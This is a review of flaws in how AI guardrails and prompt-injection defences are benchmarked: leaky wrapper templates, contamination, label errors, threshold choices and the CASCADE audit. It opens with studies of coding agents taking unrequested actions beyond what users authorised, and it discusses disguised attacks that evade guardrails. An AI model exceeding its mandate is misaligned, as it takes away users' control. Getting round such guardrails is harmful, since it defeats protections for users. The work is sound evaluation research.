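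The researchers ran 76 such scenarios with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. With Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6, removing the statement raised the share of runs with unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%, or 13 scenarios. If the statement made no difference, the chance of all 13 differences being in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)¹³, or about one in 4,000. The rate also rose with the two other models they tried, from 3.9% to 15.8% and from 3.9% to 21.1%.

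The effect is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the scenarios. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand and treat the result as an upper bound. In their main benchmark of 500 scenarios, which also varies the style of the request and the contents of the folder, the difference for the same agent and model was 2.6 points instead of 17.1. Repeating one of the hand-picked tests with a different random seed gave 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

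The choice of scenarios also affects comparisons between studies. *SNARE* (2026), which generates scenarios to provoke such behaviour, found it in 19.51% of harmless tasks, compared with an average of 10.8% in Qu and colleagues' main benchmark.

Testers can state the limit to measure whether the agent obeys it, or omit it to measure whether the agent can infer it. If they omit it, graders need a standard for judging actions that nobody mentioned. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses the user's "effective mandate", meaning what a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised. This standard covers cases that no list could anticipate, but reasonable graders may disagree about what the mandate includes, so testers should measure how often they do.

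### Whether a written scope is too narrow

A precise scope makes a result less general. If a benchmark's labels follow one bank's rules, a hospital can learn little from the score, and even another bank may have different rules about off-topic questions. Developers who want to compare products for many customers therefore have a reason to prefer broad labels such as "harmful".

Broad labels don't make the result more general, however. The score still depends on someone's decision about what counts as harmful, even if nobody wrote it down. It is better to report results for each policy separately. The bank's testers could publish both 91.5% and 76.5%, and they would need to relabel only 30 prompts to get the second figure. Where testers have recorded the facts of each case separately from the verdict, as Song and colleagues did, a program can apply another policy to the same cases.

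Reporting a separate result for each policy requires more data. If testers divide 1,000 independent cases equally among ten policies, the margin of error at 90% accuracy grows from 1.9 points for the full set to about 5.9 for each policy. Results for ten policies also don't reliably predict the result for an eleventh, as PolicyShiftGuard's lower F1 on new policies shows. A company whose rules differ from all the published ones still has to label some cases under its own policy.

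## Missing provenance of prompts and labels

A prompt and its label don't show whether the guardrail was trained on that prompt, whether a program made it from another prompt, or who chose the label. *Baszta* (2026) presents a safety classifier for Polish text, which its developers planned to test on six public benchmarks, including PL-Guard and an adversarial version of it, each with 900 prompts. The classifier's training data contained 899 of the PL-Guard prompts and 765 of the adversarial ones. PL-Guard had been attractive as training material because it was carefully labelled, and nobody noticed the overlap until the training data was audited source by source. The developers then excluded both benchmarks.

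### What each record should carry

The training data for Baszta did list its sources, so the cause was easy to find. The table lists seven details that a benchmark should store with every prompt and, for each detail, an error that goes unnoticed when it is missing.

| Detail | Error that goes unnoticed without it |
|---|---|
| Source and version | The guardrail was trained on the same collection, or the source has since corrected the label |
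| Date | The prompt was public before the guardrail was trained |
| Licence | Testers removed prompts they couldn't redistribute, so the published set differs from the one they scored |
| Written by a person or a model | The guardrail recognises one model's writing style instead of the attack |
| Parent prompt | Several versions of one prompt count as independent tests |
| Who labelled it | A program's guess passes for human judgement |
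| Labelling policy | The guardrail loses points for following a different rule |

Only the licence has no direct effect on a score, but it determines whether outsiders may obtain the prompts and check the other six items.

A vague or wrong provenance entry can be worse than none. The CASCADE corpus has a provenance field with eight values, one of which is "synthetic". In an earlier version of their audit, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş treated the 830 records in this class as original material, but 826 of them consist of another text inside a fixed template. Other records carry the names of well-known security projects, such as OWASP and Promptfoo. A reader would reasonably take them for independent tests, but CASCADE's developers wrote them from the category names in those projects' catalogues.

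Accurate source names also make stricter tests possible. Faulkner and colleagues, for example, needed these names so they could leave out one whole dataset at a time, which keeps overlap within a dataset from inflating the results. This method can still fail if two datasets drew on the same earlier collection, so a record should list the original source as well as the dataset that reused it.

### Templates that reveal the label

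Developers often enlarge a prompt-injection benchmark by placing existing prompts inside fixed text, called a wrapper, that imitates a message from a tool. In the CASCADE corpus, 3,281 of the 5,000 records (65.6%) were made this way, using five wrappers. The corpus doesn't include a record of which original prompt each one contains, and the script that wrapped the prompts no longer exists. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş nevertheless found the originals of 3,240 wrapped records by comparing the enclosed texts with the rest of the corpus.

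Four of the wrappers appear only around malicious prompts, and each contains an attack phrase of its own. The fifth is neutral and appears only around benign prompts. The wrapper therefore identifies the label of every wrapped record. To measure how much this matters, the auditors scored a rule that calls a text malicious if it begins with one of the four malicious wrappers, and otherwise calls it benign:

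| | Rule that reads only the wrapper | C1, with 93 text patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 72.84% | 61.05% |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 6.05% |
| Precision | 100% | 95.85% |
| Accuracy | 81.10% | 71.06% |

The rule catches all 2,534 wrapped attacks and misses all 945 unwrapped ones. It would be useless in practice because attackers have no reason to use these four wrappers. But it beats a real rule engine on every measure without reading any of the prompts, so a high score on this corpus is weak evidence that a guardrail can recognise attacks.

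#### The same text with and without a wrapper

The saved verdicts also show how wrapping changed the results, because the corpus usually contains both a text and its wrapped version. There are 747 benign pairs and 2,493 malicious pairs. The table gives the share of texts that each configuration flagged, counting both blocks and referrals as flags for C2.

| | Text alone | Same text wrapped |
|---|---|---|
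| Benign, C1 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Benign, C2 | 21.2% | 3.2% |
| Malicious, C1 | 42.6% | 67.6% |
| Malicious, C2 | 86.0% | 98.0% |

Wrapping makes both classes easier for C2 to classify. It removed 139 false positives and created five. It also added 324 detections and lost 25. Some texts appear in several pairs, but the direction is the same when each source text counts once. By that count, wrapping lowered the flag rate for 102 of the 549 benign texts and raised it for four.

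The extra detections occur because the malicious wrappers add an attack phrase to texts that may have been hard to recognise. Part of the fall in false positives comes from the filter that reacts to words such as "password". It checks only the first 100 characters, and the benign wrapper fills 96 of them, so it checks almost none of the user's text. This explains 22 of the 139 removed false positives, but not the other 117.

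C2's published false-positive rate of 11.7% is an average of two different rates. C2 flagged 19.9% of the 774 unwrapped benign records and 3.2% of the 747 wrapped ones, or 178 of 1,521 in total. If the developers had wrapped four fifths of the benign records instead of about half, the same guardrail would have had a rate of 6.5%.

Without wrapped records and exact copies, 1,255 texts remain. The results on these are considerably worse:

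| | Recall, full corpus | Recall, distinct unwrapped texts | False-positive rate, full corpus | False-positive rate, distinct unwrapped texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 61.05% | 43.48% | 6.05% | 6.01% |
| C2 | 94.77% | 85.84% | 11.70% | 21.13% |

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş consider the figures for unwrapped texts the best available estimate of how CASCADE would perform on independently collected material. These figures may still be too favourable, because the developers tuned the system on these texts too.

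One reason to keep wrapped prompts is that CASCADE is supposed to inspect messages from tools, which bare sentences don't closely resemble. But real tools send harmless messages in the same formats that attackers exploit, while this corpus uses one wrapper for benign text and others for malicious text. The auditors recommend using neutral wrappers on both classes, storing the parent of each wrapped prompt, and reporting the unwrapped results separately. They also recommend publishing the score of a rule that classifies prompts by their wrapper alone, which can be written in a few lines of code.

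### Overlap with the guardrail's own material

A guardrail can also score well because its developers built it from the test prompts. Of the 561 distinct texts in the reference set C2 uses for comparison, 412 appear word for word in the corpus, where they account for 609 records.

The obvious check is to remove the 609 records and recompute the scores. C2's recall then rises slightly, from 94.77% to 94.94%, and its false-positive rate falls from 11.70% to 9.94%. An earlier version of the audit concluded from such figures that the overlap had not inflated the results. Separating the wrapped records from the unwrapped ones gives a different picture:

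| Malicious records | Number | C2 recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unwrapped, in the reference set | 303 | 92.41% |
| Unwrapped, not in the reference set | 642 | 83.18% |
| Wrapped | 2,534 | 97.99% |
| All | 3,479 | 94.77% |

C2 catches the shared texts about nine percentage points more often than other unwrapped texts. But its 92.41% catch rate on them is still below the average for the whole corpus, because the wrapped records are so easy. Removing the shared texts therefore raises the average. About nine in ten of the shared records are unwrapped, so the check removed mostly hard cases.

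The nine-point difference doesn't prove that the reference set caused the better results. Developers tend to choose typical attacks as reference examples, and typical attacks may be easier to catch anyway. C2 also did no better on unwrapped benign texts in the reference set, wrongly flagging 21.77% of those 248 texts and 19.01% of the 526 others.

C1 could serve as a control because it doesn't use the reference set. If C1 also catches a higher proportion of the 303 shared attacks than of the 642 others, the shared attacks are probably easier. Anyone can make this comparison from the published verdicts. A more direct test would be to remove the shared texts from the reference set and rerun C2.

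With trained guardrails, the overlap is usually between the benchmark and the training data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* compares its benchmarks with 736,803 texts from the guardrail's training corpus and reports an overlap of 27.1% for a Russian prompt-injection set, 10.0% for the attacks in S-Eval and 3.2% for ToxicChat. The developers had used the Russian set's original repository as a training source and had also built disguised attacks from some of the set's prompts. The S-Eval overlap came entirely from one category of attack, whose public wrappers appear word for word in the training data.

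Text matching misses translated or disguised copies, but a record of each prompt's parent would reveal the connection however much the wording had changed.

### Public prompts against new ones

Outsiders usually can't search a guardrail's training data, but they can write new prompts and see whether the guardrail does worse on them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public datasets and 145 new. Each model classified each prompt once, and the main measure was accuracy.

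Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. Young sometimes gives this drop as "57.2%", but it is 57.2 percentage points, or 62.9% in relative terms.

Some of the falls are due mostly to the new set's larger share of harmful prompts, rather than to the prompts being new. About 62% of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones (135 out of 145). A guardrail that rarely blocks anything will therefore have a lower accuracy on the new set even if its accuracy on each class is unchanged. The expected fall is the difference between the two shares, about 0.316, multiplied by the gap between the guardrail's accuracy on harmless prompts and its accuracy on harmful ones. For LlamaGuard-3-8B, which was right on 97.3% of harmless prompts and 21.8% of harmful ones, this comes to about 24 percentage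 points. The last column below gives this figure for the nine models for which Young lists separate scores.

| Guardrail | Public prompts | New prompts | Fall in points | Expected from the mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 3 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 4 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 14 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 16 |
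| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 3 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 20 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 24 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 2 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 5 |

The mix accounts for nearly all of the fall for LlamaGuard-3-8B but almost none of it for Qwen3Guard. Calculated from the published figures, Qwen3Guard's recall was about 90% on the public attacks and between 29% and 36% on the new ones.

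#### Contamination or harder prompts

Young suspects that some guardrails were trained on the public prompts (contamination). This is plausible because the largest public source is a collection of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) from 2022 and 2023, which developers had plenty of time to train on. After allowing for the mix, the three guardrails with the highest public scores also have the largest falls in score. But this pattern would appear without contamination too, because a guardrail's score can't fall much further if it already misses most public attacks.

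The new prompts were also written to be harder. A typical public prompt is an outright request for a script that hijacks other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. In one of the new prompts, the writer claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get into the vendor database. Young acknowledges that the new prompts may favour styles of attack that were expected to succeed. Across all the models, the error rate on prompts framed as business requests was 96.8%.

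Some of the new labels are also questionable. One new prompt labeled as an attack asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a new employee might also ask. The annotators agreed closely on the new prompts (κ = 0.89), so they applied similar standards, but a guardrail's developers may never have intended it to block such questions.

Harder prompts probably account for much of the fall, though Young's data can't show how much. Testers could separate this effect from contamination by writing new prompts in the blunt style of the public ones and by rewriting public prompts in a professional style. A fall on the new, blunt prompts would suggest contamination or some other dependence on the public sets, while a fall only on the professional style would suggest that indirect attacks are harder. Young also concedes that a change in prompt type or overfitting to prompt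 styles could explain the results instead of memorisation. In either case, the low scores are a useful warning for a company that expects indirect attacks.

The study has provenance gaps of its own. The prompt counts in its table of sources add up to 1,545, but the stated total is 1,445. The table also lists 500 prompts from the jailbreak collection, while the error analysis has 401. Young withheld the detailed attack templates to prevent misuse, which is reasonable but means outsiders can't fully check the new prompts or their labels.

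### Who chose the labels

A benchmark that combines existing datasets often reuses their labels. The CASCADE corpus did this, and nobody labelled its records independently. Of the eight records that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read, one was mislabelled. It was a request for software to hijack a vehicle's control system. C2 was right to flag it, but the flag counts as a false positive in the score.

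Even if the eight records were a simple random sample of the benign class, the 95% range for the class's rate of wrong labels would be about 2% to 47%. They also came from the records that only C2 had flagged, which are more likely to be mislabeled than the class as a whole.

The origin of the labels also matters for benchmarks written from scratch. In SteerBench-Work, a majority of the three human raters disagreed with the benchmark's owners, Serdar and Mertayak, on 13 of the 106 scenarios, while a panel of three language models disagreed with the owners on only three scenarios. Agreement among the human raters was moderate to good (κ = 0.69).

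The closer match with the models is weak evidence that the owners were right, because all three models are also among those the benchmark tests, and similar training may lead them to similar judgements. The human raters' labels matter more because they change one of the main findings. With the owners' labels, models are right on 98.5% of scenarios based on well-known incidents but only 63.8% of the lookalikes in which the evidence clears the action. With the raters' labels, the gap shrinks from 34.6 points to about four. Much of the apparent failure on the lookalikes therefore depends on whether the owners or the raters were right about a few cases.

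#### Human labels and automated ones

Some datasets mix human and automated labels. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026), a paper on a guardrail for Taiwanese Mandarin, uses only the 2,853 human-labelled prompts in ToxicChat's test data, whereas Artificial Analysis used 5,083 prompts from the same dataset. Of the human-labelled prompts, 362 (12.7%) are harmful, while about 7% of prompts in ToxicChat as a whole are toxic. Some of the difference may arise because the 12.7% includes jailbreak attempts that aren't toxic.

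This choice affects F1 even if every label is correct. It raises the F1 of a guardrail that blocks everything from about 13% to about 23%. Two developers' F1 scores "on ToxicChat" may therefore not be comparable.

The description "human-annotated" can also cover several procedures. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) use it for GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 cases from nine datasets, including ToxicChat and WildGuardMix. They found that carrying over the original labels introduced "mismatch and noise", so they relabelled every case. Three language models labelled each case first. If all three agreed, their answer became the label, and people judged only the rest. Language models therefore supplied 20,133 of the labels (62%), and people supplied 12,327.

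Requiring models from three companies to agree on a label is a sensible filter, but it misses mistakes that all three make. If each record included the procedure that produced its label, readers could score a guardrail separately on the human-labelled cases, which would probably be harder because the models disagreed on them.

### Audits of widely used sets

Published audits of guardrail datasets give very different rates of label error, partly because they ask different questions. One of the least favourable concerns WildGuardMix, the collection that includes the WildGuardTest benchmark. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), human annotators judged its prompts again, and 72.5% of their judgements matched the original labels. They considered 15.2% of the prompts harmful although the dataset called them safe, and 12.3% safe although the dataset called them harmful. (The three figures add up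 to 100%, so they are shares of all the prompts.)

Labels changed from safe to harmful for 18.7% of adversarial prompts, which disguise their purpose, compared with 7.0% of other prompts. The researchers suggest that the disguises misled automated labellers more than they misled people.

A guardrail that always agreed with these annotators would have an accuracy of only 72.5% against the original labels. Another guardrail that had learned the original labellers' habits could easily score higher. However, the annotators could mark a prompt as completely or only possibly harmful, and the comparison merges the two. Some of the 27.5% must be borderline prompts on which careful people disagree, not mistakes. The disagreement rate for WildGuardTest alone may also differ.

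The three models failed to agree on 38% of cases in GuardZoo, but this does not necessarily mean that the error rate is even higher there. The 38% measures disagreement between the models, not between the models and the original labels. Mo and colleagues also required the models to agree on both whether a case was safe and which of 15 categories of harm applied.

#### Checking only the guardrail's errors

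Guardrail developers often find wrong labels by reading the cases where their own product disagreed with a benchmark. *GLiGuard* (2026) reviewed such cases from five benchmarks and attributed a substantial share of the guardrail's apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably incorrect labels. For example, some prompts about covert poisoning or planned theft were labelled safe. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov et al., 2026) found similar cases where its guardrail disagreed with human labels. In one, the JailJudge dataset had labelled safe a reply that recommended cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes.

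These examples are convincing, but the method is one-sided. Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 cases has 100 wrong labels, and a guardrail's outputs match 40 of them. Auditors who read only the guardrail's apparent errors can find the other 60, and each correction raises its score. They don't check the 40 cases where the guardrail and the label are both wrong, so the score never falls. For a fair estimate, they also need to check a random sample of the cases the guardrail apparently got right.

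#### Whether auditors see the existing label

*ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of recorded agent runs, reports far fewer errors. Five members of the development team reviewed all 1,000 runs and changed the safe-or-unsafe label on only five. They made 165 corrections across 129 runs to the more detailed labels, such as the source of the risk or the type of harm. Readers can therefore trust ATBench's overall scores more than an unreviewed benchmark's breakdown by type of harm.

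ATBench's reviewers could see the existing labels and changed them only when the evidence didn't support them. Reviewing labels this way finds fewer problems than asking people to label the cases from scratch, because a reviewer may accept a label they wouldn't have chosen. This may help explain why the PolicyShiftGuard labels did better in the quality check by Song and colleagues (95% accepted) than in the blind test (88% to 90% agreement). Auditors in the quality check were told to decide whether the existing answer was reasonable, rather than work out the answer independently.

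Showing auditors the original label is an efficient way to remove clear mistakes before release, but hiding it gives a better idea of how much a guardrail's score could depend on who did the labelling. Storing the blind judgements beside the original labels lets testers score every guardrail against both and see whether the ranking changes.

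## Missing records of what was run

Two testers can run the same guardrail on the same prompts and labels and still get different scores. A cryptographic hash of the prompt set confirms that the prompts were identical, but the testers may have used different model revisions, system prompts or blocking thresholds. They may also have parsed the same output differently, or mapped the benchmark's labels differently to "allow" and "block". The order of the cases can also change the scores if the guardrail adjusts itself as it runs.

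Artificial Analysis wrote the classifier prompt for the two general-purpose gpt-oss models in its guardrail comparison. It describes their results as an exploratory baseline, not as results from official configurations.

The threshold can change a score just as easily. Suppose a classifier gives risk scores to 100 attacks and 100 harmless prompts. At a threshold of 0.5, it blocks 70 attacks and 5 harmless prompts, for an F1 of 80.0%. At 0.3, it blocks 90 attacks and 15 harmless prompts, and its F1 rises to 87.8%. A vendor that tries both thresholds on the test set and publishes the better result would report 87.8%. A rival that scores 84% at 0.5 would then look worse, although it scores higher at the same threshold.

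### What CASCADE's saved decisions exposed

The first version of the CASCADE paper described a defence with three layers and reported 95.85% precision and 61.05% recall. These figures come from 2,124 attacks caught and 92 harmless records flagged, the same counts as for C1, the rule engine on its own. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş now publish each configuration's decisions separately, so anyone can check which one produced a given score. On recall, the mistake made the system look worse, because C2, the longer pipeline, flags 94.77% of attacks if referrals count as positives.

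#### Two rule engines

The second version compared C1 with C2 to find out what the semantic stage adds to the rules. This comparison works only if C2 contains the same rules as C1. The auditors compared the rule outputs record by record and found that C2 has a different rule module. The table gives the share of texts that each module flagged, with and without a wrapper.

| | C1 | Rule module inside C2 |
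|---|---|---|
| Benign, text alone | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Benign, same text wrapped | 5.8% | 100.0% |
| Malicious, text alone | 42.6% | 43.6% |
| Malicious, same text wrapped | 67.6% | 97.8% |

The two engines behave almost identically on unwrapped texts, but C2's module flags every wrapped benign text. The later stages of C2 then clear all but 3.2% of these. On wrapped attacks, the later stages add almost nothing to the 97.8% that the rules already catch. The semantic stage therefore doesn't account for the whole rise in recall from 61.05% to 94.77%. Much of what it does is correct false alarms from a rule module that was not known about when the second version was written.

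#### A rule that stopped blocking

According to CASCADE's documentation, the pipeline blocks a request when its score reaches a threshold. C2 blocked 51 requests. A separate filter blocked 27 of them, so the documented rule must have blocked the other 24, all malicious. In the saved decisions, which are in the order of the run, those 24 are all among the first 48 requests, and the rule blocked none of the next 4,952.

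The auditors noticed that identical texts received different verdicts depending on when they arrived. The code includes a calibration component with a warm-up period, which fits this pattern. C2's recall therefore depends on the length of the run. If only blocks count as positives, recall was 0.80% over the full corpus but would have been about 7% over the first 500 records, assuming that seven in ten of those were malicious.

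The fault was visible only because the corpus happened to contain repeated texts. Testers who remove duplicates can still check for it by resending a few prompts at the end of the run, without scoring them, or by running the whole set in two different orders.

#### A filter on the wrong input

The other 27 blocks, 23 of benign requests and four of malicious ones, came from the reply filter that reacts to words such as "password". The documentation described this filter as outside the evaluation, but the test software ran it on a copy of the input because there were no replies to check. These results don't measure how well CASCADE checks real replies.

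#### Four values for one threshold

CASCADE refers a request to a person when its score is above a threshold, and the released code contains four possible values for that threshold. The deployment files select one of them, but the saved scores are inconsistent with it. Two adjustments in the policy stage leave many records with exactly the same score, and Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş worked out from these clusters which value had been used.

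The auditors could not check whether CASCADE had applied the threshold correctly. CASCADE combines several signals into a final score and compares it with the threshold, but the software saved neither the final score nor the thresholds that the calibration component supplied during the run. The auditors therefore can't tell whether the rule was supposed to behave as it did in the first 48 requests or as it did afterwards. They also can't recalculate the results at another threshold, so an estimate on held-out data would require a new run.

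The evidence for the other findings is uneven. The saved decisions and code excerpts establish that there were two rule engines and that the filter checked inputs, but the auditors did not trace either fault through the full code. They inferred the faults from their effects, which are large enough to make another explanation unlikely.

### Six defences that cannot be ranked

Other developers' reports have gaps too. They give a usable false-positive rate for only three of the six published defences that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed. The first, MCPShield, uses a language model to examine tool servers before, during and after use. The second, MindGuard, checks the model's internal attention patterns for signs of an attack. The third, by Jamshidi and colleagues, combines digital signatures, checks by a language model and simple rules.

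| Defence | Lowest false-positive rate | Highest | Main reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard | 0.9% | 38.9% | Strict or permissive threshold |
| MCPShield | 2.35% | 29.41% | Choice of language model |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | 3.0% | 21.6% | Choice of language model, and whether all the safeguards run together |

Ranking the three defences by their highest rates instead of their lowest reverses the order, moving MindGuard from first to last. Even if their developers agreed on which figure to use, the rates would not measure the same thing. MCPShield's rate is the share of harmless servers it rejects, while Jamshidi and colleagues count harmless tool calls. Each team also built or chose its own test data and its own rule for what counts as a block. The auditors did not run any of the six defences on the CASCADE corpus, so they make no claim about which is best.

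The remaining three, MCP-Guard, MCP Guardian and a set of security controls tested on 15 servers, have no usable rate. According to the abstract of the paper on the security controls, they reduce successful attacks by up to 94%. In the results table, the average reductions for the three controls in that set are 37.2%, 47.5% and 51.3%.

An incorrect figure can also remain in other papers after its source has corrected it. The first version of the CASCADE paper called its false-positive rate of about 6% a significant improvement on the 91% to 97% reported by Jamshidi and colleagues. Those numbers were the share of harmless requests that the defence had let through, printed under the wrong heading. Jamshidi and colleagues later corrected them, and the individual models' rates are now 3% to 10%, so CASCADE's rate is no longer an improvement. The auditors now cite the exact version of each preprint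 from which they take a figure.

### Evidence from cybersecurity benchmarks

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader audit, covering eight cybersecurity benchmarks, 48,662 questions and ten models. The benchmarks test language models' knowledge of subjects such as software vulnerabilities and attack techniques; they do not test guardrails. The audit divides each benchmark into five stages: building the dataset, writing the prompt, generating the output, extracting and scoring the answer, and combining the scores.

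The researchers checked eight benchmarks for 15 types of failure and found a failure in 34 of the 120 combinations. Every benchmark had at least two types of failure, and one had eight. Twelve of the 34 concerned the dataset, such as wrong labels, and the other 22 arose in the later stages. The researchers drew up the list of failures from these same benchmarks, so 34 out of 120 is not an estimate of how often such failures occur in other benchmarks.

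Some of the failures changed a score almost completely:

| Model | Change in the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Raise the output limit from 5 tokens to 16 | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| Primus-Merged | Use the sampling settings in the paper instead of the script's defaults | 17.2% | 57.2% |
| Primus-Merged | Accept answers that begin correctly instead of requiring an exact match | 0.3% | 80.0% |
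| Gemma-4 | Count unreadable answers as wrong instead of dropping them | 100.0% | 0.2% |

The company hosting GPT-5.4 rejected any request with a token limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. GPT-5.4's score of 0.3% came from letters in the error messages that the parser mistook for answers. Gemma-4 scored 100% because only two of its 1,000 answers were readable, and both were correct.

Readers usually can't find such settings in a benchmark's documentation. Berriche and colleagues checked nine settings in each of the eight benchmarks, 72 in all. The documentation left 36 undefined and contradicted the released software on eight more, so only 28 were documented correctly. No benchmark documented its stop sequence, the text that tells a model to stop writing. In one case the stop sequence was a line break, which cut off a model's output before it reached an answer.

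The researchers then ran all eight benchmarks with more uniform settings, and nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. This shows that the rankings depend on the settings. The new rankings aren't necessarily correct, because the uniform settings include debatable choices, such as whether a partly correct answer earns credit, and a language model does the grading. A second model gave the same verdict 99.6% of the time, so an error peculiar to one grader is less likely.

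A guardrail built on a language model has all these settings, and an error in any of them could distort its score in the same way. A classifier that returns only a number has no output limit or stop sequence, but it still has a threshold and a label mapping. Berriche and colleagues tested only cybersecurity benchmarks, but they expect that similar mechanical failures may occur in other fields.

Their audit also shows why testers should save raw outputs, which let them recalculate a score with another parser, scoring rule or treatment of unreadable answers. Changing the prompt or output limit requires a new run, because the model might respond differently. For a guardrail with several stages, testers should save each stage's output. CASCADE's final verdicts were enough to recount blocks and referrals but not to test another threshold.

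### Two remedies

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş turned their findings into a ten-item checklist for guardrails with several stages. The items fall into four groups:

| Purpose | What to report or release |
|---|---|
| Make the verdicts clear | 1. The decision convention and the number of cases with each verdict |
| | 2. The referral rate and the share of blocks that were correct |
| Describe the corpus | 3. Results by source, with the ratio of derived to original records |
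| | 4. The score of a rule that reads only wrappers or similar traces of how the corpus was made |
| | 5. The parent of each derived record, with the results for both |
| | 6. Duplicates and overlap with the guardrail's own material, with scores recalculated without them |
| Document the run | 7. Evidence that the configurations share the same components and that each stage received the right input |
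| | 8. Whether earlier requests affect later verdicts, with the results for repeated inputs |
| | 9. The output for each record, including the thresholds and the deciding score |
| Explain the threshold | 10. How the developers chose the operating point, and on which data |

Most of the ten checklist items require no experiment beyond a normal evaluation. The auditors say this of all ten, but item 8 needs repeated inputs, and item 7 needs the output of every stage, which developers must decide to save before the run. The list reflects the faults of one system and does not separately mention the model revision, system prompt or parser. Berriche and colleagues propose an "evaluation pipeline card" for each task that records the exact prompt, generation settings, parser and scoring rules. A separate record for each run gives the model and date. Together, the checklist and the card would cover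 nearly all the faults described above.

The second remedy controls which scores readers see side by side. *Benchmarks & Model Cards* describes Mozilla.ai's registry of benchmark results for its any-guardrail software. Each result belongs to a "comparison cohort", and the registry treats two scores as comparable only if they share the same dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and harness (the software that runs the test). It therefore keeps results on two releases of ToxicChat apart. It also separates an F1 at a threshold of 0.5 from an F1 at the best threshold, which would have prevented the misleading comparison of 87.8% with 84%. The registry shows a missing score as a dash rather than a zero.

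Every score also has a source, and a flag can mark a guardrail whose developers trained it on the test data. In the documentation's example, a prompt-injection classifier from the company deepset has an F1 of 0.91 and has this flag. But the flag is not one of the five details, so the classifier could still share a cohort with a guardrail that was not trained on the test data.

The rule also depends on how precisely people fill in the details. The example gives the dataset revision as "test", which doesn't identify a version, and the harness as "published:model-card". If two vendors' scores both had that harness label, the registry could place them in the same cohort even though each had used its own software. Comparing labels also would not have revealed that CASCADE's filter was checking the wrong text.

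Strict matching leaves fewer scores to compare, because vendors rarely test their products in exactly the same way. The registry also accepts results that contributors measure themselves with Mozilla.ai's harness, labelled with the harness version. If two products' published scores fall into different cohorts, a company can test both products with that harness and compare the new scores.

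## How pilot runs expose the flaws

A pilot run is a small trial of the whole evaluation, done to find faults before the real measurement. CASCADE's auditors had to replace two versions of their paper because they kept finding faults after publishing. A pilot could have exposed some of these faults while they were still easy to fix.

Benchmark developers run pilots. *Benchmarking Llama2, Mistral, Gemma and GPT for Factuality, Toxicity, Bias and Propensity* (2024) describes one with 200 prompts, half of them jailbreaks, which helped the team adjust its guidelines before experts wrote 5,000 more. But no published guardrail evaluation appears to report a pilot that checks for duplicates, lenient abstention scoring, unclear scope and missing provenance. The closest is *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026), which tested combinations of a guardrail and a sandbox on a coding agent,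 with 110 pilot runs and then 300 more. It presents the pilot as one of its main results, not just as a search for faults. The procedure below is therefore inferred from faults that various researchers have reported, and is not an established practice.

### Running the pilot

Suppose a benchmark has 5,000 prompts from ten sources. A pilot with 200 of them could work like this:

1. Draw 20 prompts at random from each source, and check that they cover every category and both labels. A simple random sample could miss a small source altogether.
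2. Add some control prompts with obvious answers, half of them blatant attacks and half plainly harmless questions. Send a few prompts twice, at the start and end of the run.
3. Run at least two guardrails and some trivial baselines through the software that will produce the final scores.
4. For every case, save the text the guardrail received, its raw output, the parsed verdict and the score.
5. Have two people read every case without a verdict, every case where the guardrails agree with each other but not with the label, and a random sample of the rest.

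The saved inputs matter because a guardrail may not receive the text the testers think it does. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a guardrail study, measured a significant benefit in three of four test conditions or in none, depending on which text filled one internal slot. The attack, prompts, guardrail and judge stayed the same.

People need to read individual rows because equal totals can hide different behaviour. Singh and Srinivasa found formatting checks that succeeded the same number of times but refused different harmless requests.

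Testers should also give the parser an empty string, a cut-off reply and a paragraph of prose, none of which should produce a verdict. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a study of language models as observers, had to abort two rounds of data collection because its software checks allowed any input they didn't recognise. The researchers disclosed both incidents and froze a corrected version of the software.

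### Controls with known answers

Control prompts can reveal that the software is reading the wrong part of a guardrail's output. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two guardrails, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on disguised attacks. Both are language models that answer in a fixed format, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the labels "safe" and "unsafe" at the position where the verdict should appear. One guardrail writes two line breaks before its verdict, so when the software read the first position, it measured a block rate of zero, even though that guardrail blocks almost everything.

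The software could still compare the two labels' probabilities at the wrong position, where both were near zero. Zhang and colleagues now report the combined probability of the two labels for every run and treat any value not close to 1 as a format failure. Testing a few obvious attacks would have revealed the fault too, but the probability check also shows where to look for it.

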